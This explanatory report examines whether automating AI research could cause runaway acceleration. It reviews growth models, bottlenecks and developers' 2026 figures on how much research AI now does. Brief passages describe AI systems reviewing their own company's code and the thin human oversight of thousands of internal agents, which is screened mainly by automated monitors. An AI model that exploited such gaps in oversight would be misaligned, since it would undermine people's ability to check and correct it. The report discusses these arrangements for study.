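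Some flaws in the data probably make r look too high. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from having more chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only small ones in small runs. By one calculation in Ho and Whitfill, holding the compute for experiments constant cuts every estimate by two-thirds, to below 1, though it is disputed whether compute limits research that much.

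Other flaws probably make r look too low. Most estimates count only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out later training and the tools that models use. Research effort has also probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would mean that the same progress came from a smaller increase in effort, which implies a higher r.

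It is also hard to know what to count as research in a given field. Language models use a technique called residual connections, which draws heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind the models. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. They would rather run experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements each team finds, because they don't think better statistics on the same records would help much.

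### How fast progress would speed up

The estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across the three fields, so r is about 1.4. Chan and colleagues use these values to calculate how quickly a fully automated laboratory would accelerate. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

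They start from an estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. The first nine together take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is about 500 times as efficient as at the start and is improving more than ten times as fast. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

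If λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, values that seem at least as plausible at first glance, r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings take about 75 months.

| Doubling | Months it takes if r is about 1.4 | Months it takes if r is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | about 17 | about 75 |

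If every doubling took 4.5 months, nine would take about 40 months. So with an r of 0.8, there is no explosion, and software progress slows down once AI has taken over the research and the human staff no longer grows.

The 17-month figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents is still about right, even though there is too little data to estimate either one precisely. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is about 0.72, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months, which is still fast but would give a legislature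 more than twice as long to act as 17 months would.

The example also begins at today's pace, which understates the speed-up because it leaves out the one-off jump that would come from adding millions of researchers. But it counts only software, which may overstate the speed-up. If half of today's progress comes from more compute and compute stops growing, software improving ten times as fast would make AI progress about five times as fast overall, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about ten weeks instead of five.

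If the faster series continued forever, it would fit infinitely many doublings into about 19 months, which no real system could do. Ord compares the equation to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well but stops fitting when the process nears some limit. He thinks the equation could still be a success if it described a large part of the rise before it failed. It is hard to know in advance whether it would, because economists have tested such equations only on economies where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year.

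### The condition when people still do part of the work

Developers have not automated all their research and might never do so. Cunningham and colleagues have derived a more general condition that applies while people still do some of the work. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If 1% more AI capability adds 0.5% to a company's effective research effort, the elasticity of research effort to capability is 0.5.

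To derive the condition, follow a 1% gain in software efficiency round the loop, with the number of people and chips held fixed. Call the elasticity of capability to efficiency x, and the elasticity of research effort to capability y. The 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by x%, which raises research effort by x × y%. More effort speeds up the growth of A by λ × x × y%, while harder ideas slow it by β%. Progress accelerates if λ × x × y is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives

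r × x × y > 1

The first term, r, is again the returns to research. It is also an elasticity, because on a steady path 1% more research effort eventually yields r% more efficiency. The product of the three elasticities therefore has to exceed 1. If research is fully automated and research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, as in the growth equation, then x × y equals 1 and the condition is again r > 1.

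Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 1.4, x is 0.8 and y is 0.5. The product is 0.56, so AI makes research faster, but progress cannot keep accelerating without more people or chips. If new models can do so much more of the research that y rises to 1, the product becomes 1.12 and progress does accelerate, even if people still do some essential tasks. But if r is only 0.8, the same x and y give 0.64. Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

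The 15% threshold in the last section comes from this condition. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They also find that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 does the same. The loop continues only if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by 2.7, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

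The elasticities can change, so progress may accelerate for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. One of their examples is kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels now run at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, AI systems can at most double their efficiency. The loop also depends only on the abilities that are useful for AI research. AI could improve rapidly at optimising code but much more slowly at messier work that is harder to check, and the acceleration might then have little effect on the rest of the economy.

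### Why more tasks and cheaper researchers are both needed

The elasticity condition treats capability as a single quantity. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, separates it into two ways AI can get better at research, which are learning to do more of the tasks and doing the same tasks with less compute. In his model, acceleration requires fast enough progress in both.

If AI becomes cheaper to run but doesn't learn new tasks, a developer has a huge supply of labour for the tasks AI can already do, while people remain the bottleneck in the others. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't become cheaper to run, the developer has to spread a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks, and its total supply of research labour hardly grows.

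Each requirement has its own version of r, which has to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI's running efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff (about 2.4-fold a year) and gets an r of 1.07. This means each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and it has to become at least twice as efficient to supply the next doubling.

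For the range of tasks, he uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before, and his version of r for this requirement is 3.45, far above the threshold. But the 60% comes from the lengths of 96 test tasks, and real research may contain a larger share of very long jobs.

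Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both requirements held in 49% of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, and the model ignores any shortage of compute for training and experiments. The result is more useful for showing that most of the uncertainty is about efficiency. In 37% of the runs, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough, while the opposite happened in only 7%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Frontier developers could greatly narrow this uncertainty by publishing how fast their models are becoming cheaper to run.

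### Crossing the threshold before anyone notices

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by another route. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, which works much like k in Fermi's nuclear pile. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development. Below 1, its effects fade. The number is

reproduction number = a × χ ÷ σ

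Here *a* is how strongly more capable AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the reproduction number is 0.75. If the company raises χ to 0.8 by getting better at checking and using its AI systems' output, the reproduction number rises to 1.2. The company has then crossed the threshold without a more capable model, so the threshold does not correspond to any particular level of AI ability.

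The crossing would also be hard to see. In the growth equation, suppose that λ is 1.05 and β is 1, so that r is just above 1. If one doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the next takes only about five days less. Nobody could distinguish that from the normal irregularity of AI progress, yet the acceleration would already be sustaining itself. Burtsev points out that the opposite mistake is also possible, because a company that spends heavily on people and chips can progress very fast with a reproduction number below 1. The pace of new releases or test scores is therefore a poor guide. A better sign would be that each gain in AI's research ability contributes more to the next gain than the one before it did.

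Once the number is above 1, the time between successive AI systems limits how fast the effect can grow. If the number is 1.5 and each new system takes six months, an initial gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per system, or 2.25 a year, however much the company spends.

A period above the threshold can also have effects after it ends. In one of Burtsev's simulations, AI does not help with AI research, and AGI arrives after 24 years. In another, AGI arrives after about 13 years, even though the reproduction number rises only a little above 1 and drops back well before then. He chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so these are not forecasts.

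His model also covers companies that learn from one another by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff or using the same tools. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains from the other with a strength of 0.4. The pair's reproduction number is then 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. A regulator that examined each company separately would find both below the threshold, even though the pair is above it.

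## What could slow or stop the acceleration

The growth equation in the last section includes only researchers. A laboratory also needs chips for experiments, data to train on, people for the tasks AI still does badly, and time. A shortage of any of these could hold back even a workforce of millions.

### Compute for experiments

If a developer's stock of chips stays fixed while its research staff grows 100-fold, each researcher has a hundredth as much compute for experiments. How much this slows progress depends on whether extra thought can replace the missing experiments.

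Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Researchers and compute would be substitutes if researchers could make up for a shortage of compute by choosing their experiments more carefully or learning more from small experiments. They would be complements if every promising idea needed a large trial, however skilled the researchers were. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table applies a standard formula to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, giving labour and compute equal weight.

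| Researchers, compared with the start | Research effort if the elasticity is 2 | Research effort if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 times | 1.82 times |
| 100 times as many | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times as many | 2,550 times | Just under 2 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double the effort.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the real figure from what AI companies bought. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the past decade, so a company that can easily replace people with compute should have bought far more of it per employee. They gathered data on wages, headcounts, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations.

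Their first calculation put the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Their second measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This calculation gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

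Both calculations start from the fact that companies came to use vastly more compute per employee. In the first, this happened because compute became cheaper, and in the second, because experiments had to grow along with the models. If the first explanation is right, the usual test applies, and software progress can accelerate when r is above 1. If the second is right, a software explosion is possible only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that even a human staff of constant size could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

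The data can't show which of the two estimates is right. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The headcounts also include all staff, not only researchers.

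One reply to the compute objection is that researchers can often predict how an idea will perform in a large model from tests on small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, a laboratory can run 1,000 tests with the same compute. But that is a one-off gain, so to remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions. More efficient software is not enough by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and the full-sized training run in the same proportion.

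Some algorithmic improvements seem to depend on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms made pre-training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. They suggest this may be because companies expected to have ever more compute, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best in huge training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for and find different methods, which would make the dependence on size less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

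### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. Developers have also paid experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but experts may have little to show a system that outperforms them.

In mathematics and coding, developers have found a way round this. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a proof checker or a set of software tests checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. These checks can run at any hour and at little cost. Much AI research has the same advantage, since an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure whether the program got faster.

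A biologist testing whether a molecule is toxic may have to wait for cells to grow. Other fields have no clear test of success, and Ord doubts that current methods would master them even with unlimited compute. Some of the relevant knowledge may not be in any text, for instance because people have never put it into words.

Data may have mattered more to past progress than the growth equation implies. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out poor web text seems to bring a one-time gain. The practice problems that developers use in later training are more promising, because AI systems could help write new ones. So a shortage of data seems more likely to make AI progress uneven than to stop AI from improving at AI research.

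### The tasks AI does badly

Suppose that building a new model takes 100 days of work and AI learns to do 90 of them 100 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about nine times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster saves less than one more day. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that hasn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go.

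As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck because engineers could not read the code as quickly as Claude produced it. Employees also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

The company responded by having Claude review code as well. It tested the automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. This eases the bottleneck, but it is also the arrangement that worried Britain's AI Security Institute.

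Amdahl's law is also a little too strict for research, because more of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. A laboratory that chooses experiments poorly can compensate by running more of them. Tadepalli allows for this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. By his formula, if AI could do 90% of the tasks and AI labour were unlimited, a laboratory could produce about 370 times as much research effort as its people could alone. Without substitution, the limit would be 10 times, as under Amdahl's law.

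Either limit holds only while the share of work left to people stays the same. At 99% automation, the stricter limit rises from 10 to 100. The acceleration therefore depends on how quickly that share shrinks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a network of research fields. In its model, advances in one field make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Bottlenecks in the model do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

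In one of their simulations, AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other fields, and growth in the model still becomes infinite within six years. Most of the gain comes near the end of that period, so the early years could look fairly ordinary. The model also includes hardware and the wider economy, so the result is not evidence that software alone would be enough to produce such growth. Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

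### The time each round takes

The equations in the last section treat AI progress as continuous, as if every small discovery immediately made the researchers better. In practice, a developer has to finish one improvement before using it to find the next. Ord shows that the time each round takes (the generation time) determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

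Imagine that the first round takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Because

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

infinitely many rounds fit into one year. If each adds even one point to some open-ended measure of ability, the total passes every finite number before the year is over. Now imagine that the rounds stop shrinking once they reach an eighth of a year. Only eight fit into each year after that. Eight finite improvements always add up to a finite one, however large each of them is, so there is no singularity.

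Growth of this kind reaches a singularity only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. The rounds therefore have to shrink towards zero quickly. Lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach zero too slowly, because their sum grows without limit and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

Growth can still be extremely fast if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. For example, if every round takes an eighth of a year and ability rises by 10% in the first round, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on, it grows about 18-fold in the first year and about 630-fold in the second. This is faster than exponential growth, which would multiply ability by the same factor each year, but ability never becomes infinite. Ord considers this a more realistic form of explosive growth than a singularity.

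He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. While people do the research, progress is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth could settle into a new exponential at machine speed, then level off near some limit of the hardware, the algorithms or the data. If rounds shrank from six months to two weeks and each brought the same proportional gain as before, progress in the machine-speed phase would be 13 times as fast as in the human one.

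The length of the shortest useful round of AI improvement matters much more to governments than the absence of a singularity. The most obvious obstacle is that the largest training runs can take three months or more. At that pace a developer could complete at most four full rounds a year, and progress could speed up a great deal only if each new model were a much bigger advance than the last. Developers might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly training an existing model further, or by finding methods that reach the same ability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach could help.

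An AI system can already complete some rounds of self-improvement in seconds by rewriting its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself does not change.

Adding researchers won't necessarily shorten a round of research either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers can double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find a change, make it and test it before they know what to try next. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. A million AI researchers would also have to combine their findings and avoid duplicating one another's work.

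Trammell argues that a laboratory can usefully employ only so many researchers at once, and that raising this limit itself takes research. If methods for dividing up and coordinating work improve as fast as the workforce grows, the limit has no effect on an explosion. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation could make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

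Nobody knows which of these is true, because economists have hardly studied the question. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same deadline, to find the point where extra agents stop helping.

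### Fast progress in only some abilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, which they think are more likely to accelerate in the near term.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common inference that AI with superhuman ability in every field would arrive soon after AI research is automated. The reason is that only some work is easy to check. An AI system can measure how fast a program runs, but it has no such score for whether a model shows good judgement or can learn an unfamiliar job.

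A narrow acceleration could also look broader than it is. Suppose three successive AI systems make one mistake in every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. The number of tasks between mistakes rises tenfold each time, while the success rate rises only from 99% to 99.99%. If a later system makes no mistakes, the number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but the system has only mastered those tasks. Ord notes that METR's widely used measure, the length of task that AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this.

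Progress in a narrow area might spread, however. While trying to raise a test score, an AI system could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help in many other fields. Even an acceleration limited to digital tasks that are easy to check could be dangerous, since many computer security tasks are of this kind.

### Experiments in the physical world

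Even a very intelligent system must sometimes wait for the result of an experiment. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that this sets a minimum time for inventions such as new biotechnology, however intelligent the system is. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, is mainly arguing against scenarios in which an AI system goes from superintelligence to overwhelming technological power within days or weeks.

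He tested the argument with a simulated agent that makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose the best available hypothesis, but each test takes just as long. An agent that chooses the best one 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, because the weaker agent already gets a tenth of its choices right. In the simulations, it was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when the tests were physical, compared with 9.4 when they were digital.

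That last gap partly reflects an assumption in the model, because Luuk set physical tests to take 100 times as long as digital ones and gave the agent no way to speed them up. A real laboratory could run many experiments at once or replace some of them with accurate computer simulations. But tests that have a minimum duration would still slow progress. Anthropic notes in its discussion of limits that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

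Luuk concedes that the need for physical experiments is a weaker limit in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. That need would therefore slow AI's achievements in medicine, manufacturing or weapons more than it would slow the improvement of AI itself. The delay would not necessarily make the world safer, because it may slow defences, such as vaccines, more than threats, such as viruses.

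### Which limits could prevent an explosion

A limit resolves the concern that governments act too slowly only if it prevents years of progress from happening within months, or delays this long enough for ordinary lawmaking. Diminishing returns could prevent a software-driven explosion altogether. Limited compute could also prevent one if experiments have to grow with the largest models and AI researchers can't find a way round this. The work that AI does badly could have the same effect if some essential part of research stays with people or AI takes it over too slowly, as could Trammell's limit on coordination in its most severe form.

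If a shortage of compute prevented a software explosion, AI progress could still accelerate through hardware, but more slowly. Forethought puts the chance that progress could sustain its own acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone. These estimates are judgements, but they imply that a shortage of compute could limit the acceleration to the pace at which factories and power stations can be built, which would give governments more time.

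It is harder to tell whether a minimum length for research rounds would prevent an intelligence explosion or only limit the top speed of progress. If a full round always takes three months and brings only a modest gain, the minimum would rule out an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. If the gains per round grow large, or developers can make major improvements without a new training run, it would only limit the top speed.

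Data shortages and the need for physical experiments would mostly determine which fields AI transforms first. If AI made years of progress every month in coding and computer security but advanced slowly in biology, it would still pose some of the dangers that worry Chan and colleagues, though society would have longer to prepare for others. The ultimate limits of hardware and algorithms offer the least reassurance, because AI might far surpass people before reaching them.

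## How much AI research was automated by late 2026

Several of the limits described in the last section matter only if people still do an essential part of AI research. By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading developers and ran many of the experiments, while people chose most of the questions and judged the answers. Nearly all the figures on this automation come from the developers themselves, and most measure activity, such as lines of code, rather than how much better the next model became.

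### Who writes the code and leads the work

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

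Research has not sped up nearly that much. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on it, so the company didn't save that much labour.

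In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that covers research as well as code. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without supervision. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None had reached level 5. The share Claude led had been less than 1% in February, according to Mint, and 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

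Anthropic's own models rated the tasks using Slack messages and other internal records. The result depends on how well those records show who did what, and on how fairly a model judges work done by models like itself. The scale may also exaggerate how fast the share of tasks led by Claude grew. If a slightly better model moves many tasks from just below level 4 to just above it, that share will jump, even though people do only a little less of each task.

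OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. However, an hour of an agent's time is not worth an hour of a researcher's, since an agent can spend it on a dead end. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

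OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

People already check little of this work directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software screens every action before an agent takes it. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

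### How much faster the researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, users of the best internal model reported producing about 12 times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

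These answers are guesses. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR examined the October polls and considered them very weak evidence, because employees answered informal Slack votes with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. People can even mistake a slowdown for a gain. An influential METR study in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

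Even if the figure is correct, it does not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that fivefold would be enough, if that means every researcher works five times as fast. On that view, a real fourfold gain in March would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace of progress. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company still did not believe in August that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Either the employees overestimated their gains, or much of the extra work did not help to build better models.

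### What AI systems achieve in research tests

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

A similar test from outside the company produced a much smaller gain. In July, METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of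 two older models were random noise.

METR also estimated that volunteers need about 16 hours to achieve a 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then estimated the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and a person would achieve the same improvement. AI is the better buy only below this budget. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, but they are rough because the human cost comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate.

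The two tests differ mainly in their starting points. Anthropic's code left much room for improvement, while volunteers had spent almost two years removing waste from the speedrun. AI systems in the first half of 2026 could evidently find easy gains much faster than people, but they added little where people had already found those gains. A frontier developer's own training code is probably more like the speedrun. Newer models may do better. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable, though many were unoriginal.

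Other tests cover whole research projects instead of a single program. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the AI systems' judgement and their execution. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, though workshops generally accept weaker papers than the conferences themselves.

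Agents did far better on a safety problem with a clear score. The question was how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model ended up no better than the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while Anthropic's agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%.

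The agents worked for 800 hours in total, against perhaps 80 for two people working a normal week, though their compute cost only about $18,000. A more serious limitation is that their solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic says that Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals.

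Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments from work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, with access to how the session ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposal 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

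These figures show that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher did badly. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher did well, and the models made the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind of moment is. If researchers do badly at one decision in five, a model with these two scores would make the better suggestion about 29% of the time.

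Results from ordinary work also lag behind test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts with OpenAI's internal data on the length of tasks its agents complete 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

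### Whether progress has already sped up

METR looked for a change in the pace of progress, because a developer could have impressive agents and still improve its models no faster than before. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the report, which METR published on 5 November.

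METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it considered this number very uncertain. Most of that contribution came from AI assisting people, but METR expected fully autonomous work to matter more soon.

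Outsiders cannot check the central claim about what causes the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but without that material, the best evidence of feedback rests on METR's judgement of data the public cannot see.

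There are also other explanations for part of the speed-up. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that this model jumped ahead because it was larger than earlier Claude models, in which case progress might later slow down again. The analysis also says that Anthropic may tune its models to its own tests, which would inflate their scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when METR included the unreleased models. This is evidence against a single jump. But METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate improvement.

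AI progress can also accelerate without automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. At the time, Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with developers' greater use of reinforcement learning.

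### What OpenAI's pretraining loss shows

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of progress. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A confident correct prediction has a loss near 0, a probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens.

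OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Each of these seemingly small improvements brought abilities that the previous model lacked.

OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, and the fall looks so sharp partly because the loss had barely moved in the years before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's models had improved enormously, but mostly through later stages of training and step-by-step reasoning, which this measure doesn't capture. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI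 changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the average loss could stay flat while the models got better. That would make the earlier progress look too slow and the later acceleration too sharp.

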